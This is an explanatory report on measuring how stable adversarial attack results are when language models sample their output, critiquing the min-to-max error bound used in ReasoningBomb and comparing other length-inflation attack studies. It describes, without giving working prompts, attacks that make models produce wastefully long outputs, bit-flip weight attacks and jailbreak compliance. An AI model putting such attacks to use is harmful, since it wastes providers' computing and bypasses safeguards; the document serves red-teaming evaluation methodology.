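# Measuring how stable adversarial attack results are when a language model samples its output

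## Why does the same attack give different results each time it is run?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. An adversarial attack on such a model is an input designed to make it behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. Many attacks are designed to produce forbidden content, and others to produce wasteful answers, far longer than the question needs. Researchers measure an attack by sending its prompts to a model, called the target, and recording its responses.

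The same attack often gives different results because most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random. A prompt that is refused on the first attempt may, unchanged, get a full answer on the second. Each attempt is a single draw from a distribution of possible results, and a paper that reports only one number per prompt doesn't show how wide that distribution is.

### Drawing tokens at random

At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a "weighted random choice" among the tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

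A setting called temperature, written T, controls how widely the model samples. If yᵢ is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has n tokens, the probability of drawing token i is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / [exp(y₁ / T) + exp(y₂ / T) + … + exp(yₙ / T)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that only three tokens can open the reply to an attack prompt, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0:

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
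|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "Here" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "The" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the token scores that enter the softmax, which shifts probability from the other tokens to the most likely one. The tokens in the table are partly based on reported model behavior. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, tends to open its refusals with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Its replies to harmless requests begin in more varied ways, and the most likely first token is "Here", with an average probability of 0.26.

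If "I" always led to a refusal and the other two tokens always led to an answer, the imaginary attack would succeed in about one in three attempts at T = 1 and one in seven or eight at T = 0.5. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 87% at T = 1 and 51% at T = 0.5.

The model also samples every later token at random. If the most likely token has a 98% chance at each of 200 steps, the model will choose it at every step in fewer than 2% of attempts. Long answers are therefore rarely repeated word for word at ordinary temperatures, so it is more useful to measure how often the differences matter.

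### How one token can redirect a response

A difference in one sampled token usually matters little, as when one synonym replaces another and the meaning stays the same. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the exceptions. They took one response as a base path, substituted other tokens that the model had rated as likely at each position, and had the model finish the text many times from each substitution. They call a token a forking token if replacing it sharply shifts the final answers. Their simplest example is a story that starts with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship.

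They found many such forks in GPT-3.5 across seven tasks, some of them at punctuation marks. On one factual question, the correct answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in the same wrong name. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows forks of the same kind in the newer Llama-3.2-3B. In one arithmetic problem, a comma in place of the word "invited" led to a solution that left the birthday host out of the count. The researchers caused this switch by altering the model's internal state, and they present their three cases only as illustrations.

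For many attacks, the result depends mainly on whether the model refuses or complies, and this can be settled very early in its response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, refused on some attempts and complied with on others. The researchers gave the model one of its own opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations. One opening consistently led to compliance, while another with almost the same meaning consistently led to refusal. They found this surprising because a reasoning model might be expected to weigh the request over many sentences. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second small model distilled from the same teacher model. Because both models are small, it remains unclear whether large models settle on refusal or compliance as early.

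When one run refuses and another complies, the responses can differ in length as well as content, because a refusal can end after a sentence while a compliant answer may run for pages. Models that reason before answering add another source of variation. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points to the hidden reasoning tokens they produce before the visible answer, and cites measurements in which repeated calls with the same query varied substantially in cost.

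### Items, runs and outcomes

To measure this variation, researchers need to count prompts and responses separately. An item is one attack prompt with fixed wording, and a run is one response that the target model samples for that item. Ten runs of each of 50 items give 500 responses, but the number of items is still 50.

The outcome is whatever the researcher records about a run, such as the length of the output in tokens, a graded score (for instance, harmfulness from 1 to 10), or a label of success or failure. Scores and labels usually come from a judge, most often a second language model that applies a rubric to the response.

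How stable an attack looks depends on which outcome is measured. Three runs of the same attack can produce outputs of 180, 420 and 950 tokens and all count as successes, so the results vary a great deal in length but not in success.

Evaluators also set a token limit, the maximum number of tokens a run may produce. A low limit can change the outcome by cutting off a run before the part of the answer that matters appears. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the result on 197 of 512 items and harmed none. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 made almost no difference. The two settings agreed on 99.47% of 1,319 answers, and runs used only 2.9 more tokens on average. Those tests used ordinary benchmark questions, and an attack designed to lengthen output may reach a much higher limit. When many runs reach the limit, the measured spread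 in length also narrows, because those runs all stop at the same count.

### Where chance enters

Attack results can vary even before the target model responds, because many attack methods search for a working prompt at random. Repeating the search with a different seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) produces different prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) distinguish this randomness in generating the attack from randomness in evaluating it, where both the target's response and the judge's verdict can vary. The hardware and software that run the model also introduce small numerical differences.

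Running one item repeatedly fixes only the attack prompt by design, so chance in generating the attack does not affect the spread of results. That spread shows how reliably a finished prompt works, but not whether the attack method would find an equally good prompt if someone ran it again. The evaluator deliberately lets the target model's sampling vary, because the test measures that variation. The judge and the serving system also vary unless the evaluator controls them.

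Counting tokens requires no judge, so any spread in output length comes from the target and the serving system alone. Graded scores and success labels also include the judge's own inconsistency. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured that inconsistency using pairs of byte-identical responses. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature, gave different labels to 0.44% of such pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Both rates are low, but they differ eightfold between the two target models, so an evaluator cannot rely on a figure from another study. Larsen used plain harmful requests, without any attack wording. Attacks may well produce more borderline responses, and Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the labels on such responses flip most easily. In their tests, setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the effect, so that ten verdicts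 gave the same success rate as one.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

The obvious fix is to set the target's temperature to zero as well. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same text.

Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds fell from 23.6% at temperature 1 to 5.1% at temperature zero. Across the four models, between 4.9% and 12.0% still changed at zero. Noise in the judge's labels accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes for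 Qwen 2.5 7B. The text of the responses also varied, with Qwen giving five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama.

Models hosted on company servers also give different results from run to run. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five such models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs. An earlier version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), lists the settings as temperature zero and a fixed seed, and its models included GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

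Results on individual questions varied more than the averages, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of the questions correctly in at least one run, but only 3% correctly in all ten. The text sometimes varied even when the answer did not. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs of a question, but it chose the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions.

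The problem persists in newer models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at temperature zero, and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some providers do not offer this setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature, so repeated runs are the practical way to learn how much its output varies.

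Results differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A server usually batches requests from many users, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how each of a server's computations can be deterministic while its users see results that are not. Willison (2025) quotes that post's central claim that results vary mainly because the load on the server, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. The number and type of graphics processors also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

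Most rounding differences have no effect, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, constructed such a near-tie and shifted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model by no more than a hundred-millionth in each direction. Neighbouring points on their grid of shifts gave different winning tokens 15 to 16% of the time. Once the winner changes, the model continues the response from a different token, as it does after a random draw.

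Khan and Kumar R tested this explanation in *Vega-Fafnir* (November 2026). They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with greedy decoding on 150 prompts and a limit of 128 tokens, then changed only the execution path, the way the computer carries out the same calculation. Checking four guessed tokens in a single pass, a common technique for speeding up a model, changed the output on 90 prompts (60%). Processing prompts in batches of four changed it on 104. Repeating the original path exactly on 60 of the prompts changed none of the outputs. Whenever an output changed, the top two logits at the first changed token were within 0.375 of each other.

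The 60% figure comes from one small model on one graphics processor, and it depends on output length. Only 32% of the outputs had diverged by the 64th token, and the length limit cut off 124 of the 150 original outputs, so longer responses would probably have diverged more often. However, the text can change without changing the outcome. *RCCM* (2026), a study of reasoning prompts, collected 960 repeat responses at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Only 230 matched the original text exactly, but 882 kept the same correctness label.

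Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with a deterministic mode that slows generation by about 34% on average. The software also accepts a seed for each request, which makes a run repeatable even above temperature zero. This is useful for checking someone else's result, but repeating a run with the same seed gives the same sample each time. People who attack a public chatbot get a new sample with every attempt, so evaluators still have to run each item with several seeds to measure how much attackers' results would vary.

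## How is the minimum-to-maximum error bound calculated, and what did it show?

Once an evaluator has run each item several times, a simple way to describe the variation is to halve the difference between the highest and lowest outcomes. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to attacks that make a model write far more than a question needs. They report it after a ± sign beside each average length and cite it as evidence that their attacks give stable results. The ± sign here doesn't have any of its usual statistical meanings, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

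### From repeated runs to one percentage

Suppose an evaluator has n items and runs each of them several times. Let Lᵢⱼ be the outcome of run j of item i, here the output length in tokens. The half-range of item i is

hᵢ = (maxⱼ Lᵢⱼ − minⱼ Lᵢⱼ) / 2

where maxⱼ and minⱼ pick out the largest and smallest outcomes among that item's runs. The mean half-range is the average over all items:

H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

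If mᵢ is the average outcome of item i over its runs, the mean outcome for the whole set is

M = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

and the relative error bound is the first average divided by the second:

B = 100% × H / M

Here is an invented example with three items and three runs of each:

| Item | Output lengths (tokens) | Mean | Half-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000; 12,000; 14,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
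| 2 | 4,000; 5,000; 9,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 32,768; 32,768; 31,768 | 32,435 | 500 |
| Average | | 16,812 | 1,667 |

A paper would report this result as 16,812 ±1,667, which gives a relative error bound of 1,667 / 16,812, or 9.9%. The evaluator divides only after calculating both averages. Averaging the three items' individual percentages (16.7%, 41.7% and 1.5%) would instead give 20.0%. The 9.9% figure is lower because it gives more weight to long outputs, and item 3 is both the longest and the steadiest.

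The number after the ± sign is the half-range, which is the distance from either the shortest or the longest run to the point midway between them. When the runs are lopsided, the mean differs from this midpoint, so a band of that size around the mean does not contain all the runs. For item 2, the midpoint is 6,500 tokens but the mean is 6,000, so 6,000 ±2,500 runs from 3,500 to 8,500 and leaves out the longest run, which had 9,000 tokens.

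The mean half-range measures only how much runs of the same item vary, not how much the items differ from one another. In the example, it is 1,667 tokens, although the item averages range from 6,000 to 32,435 tokens.

The ± figure is also not a margin of error for the overall average. Taking the runs in the order listed, the first run of every item gives an average of 15,589 tokens, the second 16,589 and the third 18,256. Half the gap between the highest and lowest averages is 1,333, less than the mean half-range of 1,667. It can never be larger than the mean half-range, and the two are equal only when all the items have their highest counts in the same run and their lowest counts in the same run. With 150 items, the highs and lows mostly cancel, so the overall average is much steadier than the ± figure suggests. The 15% accuracy gap that Atıl and colleagues reported between the best and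 worst of ten runs is a difference between averages, so it is a different quantity from the mean half-range.

Liu and colleagues call the half-range "sample-wise variance", but it is not a variance. A variance is calculated from the runs' squared distances from their mean, so its unit here would be squared tokens. For item 2, the sample variance is 7,000,000. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 2,646 tokens, which is close to the half-range of 2,500. With exactly three runs, the half-range is always between 87% and 100% of the sample standard deviation, so a reader who took it for a standard deviation would not be badly misled. The two measures diverge as the number of runs grows.

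In the same paper's chart of reasoning tokens, each error bar instead runs from the average of the items' minimums to the average of their maximums. In the example above, the bar would run from 15,256 to 18,589 tokens. Its length of 3,333 tokens is twice the mean half-range, and the mean of 16,812 is slightly below its centre. Comparing the bar's full length with a ± figure from the paper's tables would therefore make the variation look twice as large.

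### How Liu and colleagues set up the measurement

The attacks in this study aim to waste the computing power of whoever runs the model. Liu and colleagues estimate that the computing power a request uses is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens in the prompt, reasoning and answer, so output length is a natural outcome to record. Their main measure is completion tokens, which covers everything the model generates, and they also count reasoning tokens separately.

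The study tested ten target models. Two, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, do not write out their reasoning before answering. Five are open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron-3-Nano and two versions of Qwen3. The other three are commercial: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. All ten date from 2025 or the last weeks of 2024, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

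The attack had three settings, which limited the attack prompt to 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Each setting had 150 prompts. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary questions, 30 problems from the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students), puzzles written by a model without special training for the task, and several earlier attacks.

Every prompt was run three times on each target. The open models used their own recommended sampling settings, which brings the test close to normal use. However, the models may have run at different temperatures, so a difference in stability between two of them may partly reflect their settings. The token limit was 32,768 for the open models and 64,000 for the commercial ones.

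Running 150 prompts three times produced 450 responses per open model for each attack setting. To avoid burdening the commercial services, the researchers used only a 10% subsample on them, or 15 prompts and 45 responses per model. The same rule reduces the 30 competition problems to three. The published averages give all ten models equal weight, so for each attack setting the three commercial models account for 30% of the average but only about 4% of the responses (135 of 3,285).

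Because the runs repeat fixed prompts, the half-ranges do not capture random variation in how the attack was produced. All 150 prompts in a setting came from a single trained prompt generator.

### What the averages showed

These are the average results for completion tokens in the January 2026 version of the paper:

| Prompts | Mean completion tokens | Mean half-range | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
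| Attack, 128-token setting | 17,096 | ±2,410 | 14.1% |
| Attack, 256-token setting | 18,759 | ±2,958 | 15.8% |
| Attack, 512-token setting | 17,570 | ±2,648 | 15.1% |
| Competition mathematics problems | 11,926 | ±2,130 | 17.9% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model, without reasoning | 13,904 | ±2,479 | 17.8% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model, with reasoning | 12,201 | ±2,434 | 20.0% |
| Engorgio, an earlier attack, 128-token version | 731 | ±734 | 100.5% |

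Liu and colleagues conclude that their attacks "combine higher means with lower variability" and remain stable when the target samples its output. They report a relative error bound for completion tokens 11% to 21% lower than that of the most stable comparison set. These are relative differences, and the largest gap, between 14.1% and 17.8%, is 3.7 percentage points.

For the eight models that reason, the results for reasoning tokens were similar. The relative error bounds were 12.1%, 14.1% and 13.9% for the three attack settings and 17.9% for the competition problems.

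The figures support a limited version of this conclusion. On average, an attack prompt produced very long outputs in all three runs, and their lengths varied little relative to that average. A prompt that averages 17,000 tokens and varies by 2,400 either way is expensive for the provider on every run.

The claim of lower variability is weaker because it holds only when the half-range is divided by the mean. In tokens, all three attack settings varied more than the competition problems did, with half-ranges of 2,410 to 2,958 compared with 2,130. The researchers also compare the percentages directly, without testing whether gaps of two to four points could arise by chance. This is a real possibility because they used a subsample of three competition problems on each commercial model.

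The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. In the 128-token setting, the relative error bound was 28.1% on MiniMax-M2 and 1.1% on Nemotron-3-Nano, whose average output was within 240 tokens of the limit. MiniMax-M2 accounted for 31% of the mean half-range in that setting. A different set of ten models could easily have changed the average by more than the gap between the attacks and the competition problems.

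The results on MiniMax-M2 also account for the most striking number in the table, Engorgio's 100.5%. On that model, Engorgio's prompts averaged 4,886 tokens with a mean half-range of 6,909. The half-range can exceed the mean when one run is much longer than the other two. Here the longest run exceeded the shortest by an average of 13,818 tokens (twice 6,909), while the three runs together averaged 14,658 (three times 4,886). The longest run therefore averaged about 14,000 tokens, and the other two combined averaged at most 840.

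For many of these prompts, then, one run in three went on far longer than the others. An evaluator who ran each prompt once could have missed this instability or badly overstated the attack's effect. However, it occurred on only one of the ten targets. Engorgio was consistently ineffective on the other nine, where its outputs averaged 269 tokens with a mean half-range of 48. This gives a relative error bound of 18.0%, almost the same as for the competition problems.

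The paper also reports unstable results on single models for an attack it labels ICL, which had a relative error bound of 81.4% on Nemotron-3-Nano and 88.3% on Qwen3-32B. Across all ten models, the attack averaged 7,928 ±2,840 tokens, a relative error bound of 35.8%. This is still more than twice the bound for any of the three new attack settings, so their contrast with ICL is much more reliable than their contrast with the competition problems.

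### How other studies of length attacks report variation

Studies in this field have no standard way of reporting results. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow models down or raise their running costs. It finds that results often can't be compared because researchers measure different things, such as time, energy, computation or generated tokens. Two other attack studies from 2026 count output tokens, as Liu and colleagues did, but treat variation differently.

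*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search for attack prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues rerun finished prompts. The paper's main results come from one representative search per model and problem set. An appendix reports the mean and standard deviation over ten searches with different random seeds on each of three sets of mathematics problems. Each of these "ten independent runs" is a new search, not another response to the same prompt.

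The table shows the average output length in tokens, as a mean ± one standard deviation over the ten trials:

| Problem set | Unmodified problems | Prompts found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 467 ±208 | 5,041 ±1,708 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 578 ±209 | 6,270 ±1,339 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2,445 ±1,401 | 19,828 ±5,466 |

The ± values combine several sources of randomness. Each search starts from ten randomly drawn problems, involves further random choices, and measures each prompt with a single sampled response. The column for unmodified problems involves no search, yet on SVAMP its standard deviation is 45% of the mean, so that variation must come from the draw of problems and the target model's sampling.

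For the attack prompts, the target's sampling probably accounts for only a small part of the variation in results. In the main experiments, each average covers the ten prompts in the search's final set, with one response to each. If the appendix follows the same procedure, averaging shrinks chance differences between single responses by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). For sampling alone to produce the standard deviation of 1,708 tokens on SVAMP, single responses to the same prompt would need a standard deviation of about 5,400 tokens, which is more than their average length. It is more likely that some searches ended with better prompts than others.

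The figures for MATH need some caution. The table gives the same standard deviation on MATH, 5,466, for two different quantities, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The mean of 19,828 is also well above 13,007, the highest MATH average in the main results. The appendix does not name its target model, so a reader cannot tell whether the mean is higher because the representative searches were unlucky or because the target was different.

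Wang and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 100%. This is a share of searches, not of items or responses. A search succeeded if its prompts produced longer outputs than both the unmodified problems and a set of problems with missing information. All ten searches succeeded on each problem set, which is good evidence that the method usually works. But a method that succeeded 90% of the time would still have a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten searches.

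The two ± values should not be compared. Suppose, as an extreme example, that one search finds prompts that always produce 4,000 tokens and a second finds prompts that always produce 10,000. Every half-range is zero because no prompt's output length varies, but the standard deviation over the two searches is 4,243 tokens.

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that changes a few bits in a model's stored weights so that ordinary prompts produce very long outputs. For each of ten models, it reports the average output length over 100 prompts and the limit-hit rate, the share of runs that stop only because they reach the 2,048-token limit, but it gives no measure of spread.

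On Vicuna-7B, the average length after the attack was 1,874 tokens and the limit-hit rate was 90%. The ten outputs that stopped on their own must therefore have averaged about 308 tokens, not far above the model's normal average of 215. The attack seems to have worked either fully or hardly at all on any given run, and a reader could not see this from the average and half-range alone.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of random sampling by varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0. On Llama-3-8B, the limit-hit rate fell from 100% at low temperatures to 71% at temperature 1, and on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 98% to 84%. Wider sampling therefore weakens the attack on average, but the test does not measure how much the results for a single prompt vary at a fixed temperature. A rate of 71% could mean that 71% of prompts always reach the limit and the rest never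 do, or that every prompt reaches it on 71% of its runs. Distinguishing these cases would require running the same prompts repeatedly.

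## How much can a range over three runs tell you?

Liu and colleagues base their ± figures on three runs per prompt. The minimum and maximum describe only those runs, and a fourth run would be longer than all three or shorter than all three about half the time.

### The chance that the next run falls inside the range

The calculation needs one assumption, which is that the order of the runs carries no information. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable. Suppose an evaluator runs an item n times and then once more, and no two outputs have the same length. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the longest, so the chance that the last one is the longest is 1/(n + 1). The chance that it is the shortest is the same. In every other case it falls inside the range of the earlier runs, which gives a probability of

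1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

| Earlier runs | Chance that the next run falls inside their range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |
| 199 | 99% |

These figures hold for any shape of distribution. If some outputs have equal lengths, the next run falls inside the range, or on one of its ends, at least as often as the table shows. The assumption fails if something changes between runs, for instance if a provider replaces the model after the third run.

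An evaluator who runs 150 items three times each and then runs each item once more should expect about 75 of the new runs to fall outside their item's earlier range. About half of those would be longer than any of the item's earlier runs. Someone paying for the computing power cares mostly about these longer runs, and the chance that an item's next run costs more than any of its first three is 25%.

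The 50% is an average over items, and the share covered for a single item can be far from it, because its three runs may happen to fall close together or far apart. SigmaZone's *Nonparametric Method*, a help page for statistical software, gives the distribution of the share that a range covers. For three runs, the range covers less than a fifth of an item's possible outcomes about 10% of the time, and more than nine-tenths of them less than 3% of the time.

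A guarantee for one particular item takes many more runs. Samuel Wilks published the method for finding the number in 1941. The probability that the range of n runs covers at least a share p of the item's distribution is

1 − n pⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1) pⁿ

For this probability to reach 95%, an evaluator needs 8 runs to cover half of the distribution, 22 to cover 80%, 46 to cover 90% and 93 to cover 95%. The 39 runs in the table cover 95% on average, but the chance that they cover at least 95% for any one item is only 59%. SigmaZone calculates that with 25 runs the chance is 35.8%. The ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* includes a distribution-free method for setting such limits, which requires only that the outcome be continuous. Token counts are whole numbers, but this makes little difference when they run into the thousands.

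### Why more runs give a wider range

Adding a run can widen a range but never narrow it. An evaluator who does more than three runs will therefore tend to report a larger error bound, which makes the attack look less stable.

For outcomes that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), statisticians have known the size of this effect for a century. Quality Digest describes how L.H.C. Tippett, a student of Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, worked out the average range of normal samples in 1925, using calculus and hand calculation. Factories still use his constants, known as d2, in charts that monitor whether a production process stays steady. SAS's *D2 Function* defines d2 as the expected range of a sample when the standard deviation is 1. The second column below comes from O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants*, and half of each value is the expected half-range:

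| Runs per item | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected half-range | Compared with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.693 | 0.85 | – |
| 5 | 2.326 | 1.16 | 37% larger |
| 10 | 3.078 | 1.54 | 82% larger |

Liu and colleagues reported a mean half-range of 2,410 tokens over three runs per prompt in their 128-token setting. If output lengths were normally distributed and no token limit applied, ten runs per prompt would have given about 4,380 tokens for the same attack on the same models. A reader who compared that ten-run figure with a rival attack's three-run figure could misjudge which attack was steadier.

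Dividing each half-range by its constant (0.85 for three runs, 1.54 for ten) gives two estimates of the standard deviation, which can be compared. The correction is reliable only to the extent that the results follow a normal distribution. Even for normally distributed results, the range keeps growing on average as runs are added. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) plots the constants for samples of up to 1,000 and finds that they grow roughly with the logarithm of the sample size.

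The half-range of a single item is also very noisy. According to SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants*, the range of three normal values has a standard deviation 0.888 times that of the values themselves, which is 52% of the average range. Two equally variable prompts can easily have half-ranges that differ by a factor of two or three. Averaging over items removes most of this noise. If all items varied equally, the typical error in the mean half-range would be about 4% with 150 items and 14% with the 15 prompts that Liu and colleagues ran on each commercial model. The errors would be larger if a few items accounted for most of the variation. With thousands of items, the mean would be precise, but it would still depend on the number of runs.

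### Four meanings of the ± sign

Papers print a ± sign in front of at least four different quantities. The table shows what each would be for one item from the earlier invented example, with runs of 4,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens:

| Quantity | Calculation | Printed result | What happens with more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-range | (9,000 − 4,000) / 2 | 6,000 ±2,500 | Grows or stays the same |
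| Standard deviation | Square root of the sample variance, 7,000,000 | 6,000 ±2,646 | Settles near a fixed value |
| Standard error of the mean | 2,646 / √3 | 6,000 ±1,528 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 4.303 × 1,528 | 6,000 ±6,572 | Shrinks towards zero |

The half-range and the standard deviation describe how far apart the runs are, while the standard error and the confidence interval describe how precisely the runs estimate the item's true average, meaning its average over infinitely many runs. Adding runs can make the standard error and the confidence interval as small as the evaluator wants, even if the attack's results vary widely from run to run. All four results in the table are correct, but the largest is more than four times the smallest, so a ± figure is close to useless without a label.

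The multiplier 4.303 comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for how poorly three runs estimate the standard deviation. With many runs, the multiplier falls to 1.96. The confidence interval extends from −572 to 12,572 tokens, and its lower end is impossible because no output can have a negative length. The formula assumes a bell curve, and three runs are too few to compensate if that assumption is wrong.

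None of the four is designed to predict the next run. Proschan warned about a closely related mistake in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution* (1952). Experimenters of the time often reported a mean with its "probable error", 0.6745 standard deviations, and expected half of all future observations to fall within that distance of the mean. Proschan wrote that those who used estimates from their own sample "may be seriously deluding themselves", because the expectation is correct only when the true mean and standard deviation are known.

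Proschan gives a wider band that works when the outcome is normally distributed. Its half-width is t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's distribution. For the three runs above, a band with a 50% chance of containing the next run is 6,000 ± 2,494. Its half-width is almost equal to half the range, which fits the 50% chance calculated earlier. A band with a 95% chance is 6,000 ± 13,145, or nearly five standard deviations on either side. In one of Proschan's examples, an engineer who has tested 30 batteries needs only 2.08 standard deviations on either side for a 95% chance.

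### Skewed and two-peaked lengths

Output lengths often don't follow a bell curve. Few studies run the same item often enough to show this, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives useful figures. It compares how long people and models take over 160 short puzzles about everyday situations, with 25 runs per puzzle for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B and ten for DeepSeek-R1. The puzzles are ordinary questions, so output lengths may vary more or less on attack prompts.

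Arthur calculated the standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens for each puzzle. At the temperatures the developers recommend, the median across puzzles was 0.20 on DeepSeek-R1, 0.28 on Qwen3-32B and 0.42 on GPT-OSS-20B. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a GPT-OSS-20B run one standard deviation above the typical length is 52% longer, and one that far below is 34% shorter. When the logarithms are distributed symmetrically, the lengths have a longer tail on the high side.

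Suppose an item has a median length of 1,000 tokens and the natural logarithm of its length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.42. The mean length is 1,092 tokens, and the expected half-range over three runs is 383. One run in 20 would be longer than 1,996 tokens and one in 20 shorter than 501, which is a wider spread than the 700 to 1,500 tokens or so that a reader would probably infer from 1,092 ±383. These limits are 904 tokens above the mean and 591 below it, an asymmetry that a single ± figure cannot show.

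Rare, very long runs are even harder to catch. Arthur found that some puzzles sent the models into extended "thinking loops" with very high token counts, more often with greedy decoding than with sampling. If an item goes into such a loop on 5% of its runs, three runs have a 14% chance of including one. Most evaluators would miss the loop and report a small half-range, while the rest would report a very large one because a single extreme run sets the maximum.

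Some attacks either work fully or hardly at all, which gives a distribution with two peaks. Suppose a prompt produces about 20,000 tokens on 20% of its runs and about 500 on the rest. Three runs are all short 51% of the time and all long about 1% of the time, and in both cases the half-range is close to zero. The other 48% of the time, the runs include both lengths and the half-range is about 9,750 tokens. Over many such prompts, the mean half-range would be about 4,700 tokens, though hardly any single prompt would have a half-range near that value. With ten runs per prompt, the mean would rise to about 8,700 tokens because more prompts would show both lengths.

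The average length over all these prompts would be 4,400 tokens, so a paper would report about 4,400 ±4,700. Engorgio's result on MiniMax-M2, 4,886 ±6,909, also has a ± figure larger than its average. When a prompt's runs include both short and long outputs, the half-range also doesn't show how common each kind is. It is about 9,750 whether one run in ten is long or nine in ten are, though the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker and a provider.

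### What the range does well, and the alternatives

The range still has advantages. It is easy to calculate, and using it to describe the runs requires no assumption about their distribution. It also preserves the worst and best results, which an average hides. If a prompt once produced 30,000 tokens, somebody paid for them. This is a good reason to report the minimum and maximum themselves, since neither can be recovered from half the difference between them.

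A range over three runs has a 75% chance of containing the item's true median, whatever the shape of the distribution. It misses only if all three runs fall on the same side of the median, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With six runs, the chance of containing the median rises to 97%.

With only three runs, the standard deviation is hardly better than the range for estimating spread. For a normally distributed outcome, the constants from SPC for Excel imply a typical error of 52.5% when the estimate uses the range and 52.3% when it uses the sample standard deviation. At ten runs, the errors are 25.9% and 23.9%. SAS also notes that the range becomes less efficient relative to the standard deviation as the sample grows.

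The strongest argument for the standard deviation is that its expected size barely depends on the number of runs. For any distribution that has a variance, the expected sample variance is the same with three runs as with ten. Averaging the variances over all items and taking the square root gives a pooled standard deviation, which readers can compare across studies with different numbers of runs.

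The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Purpose | Measure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation across a set of items | Pooled standard deviation | 3 per item give an error of about 4% with 150 items |
| Variation of one particular item | Standard deviation | 10 give an error of about 24%, and 50 about 10% |
| How long one item's longest outputs are | 90th or 95th percentile | 29 or 59 for a 95% chance that at least one run exceeds it |
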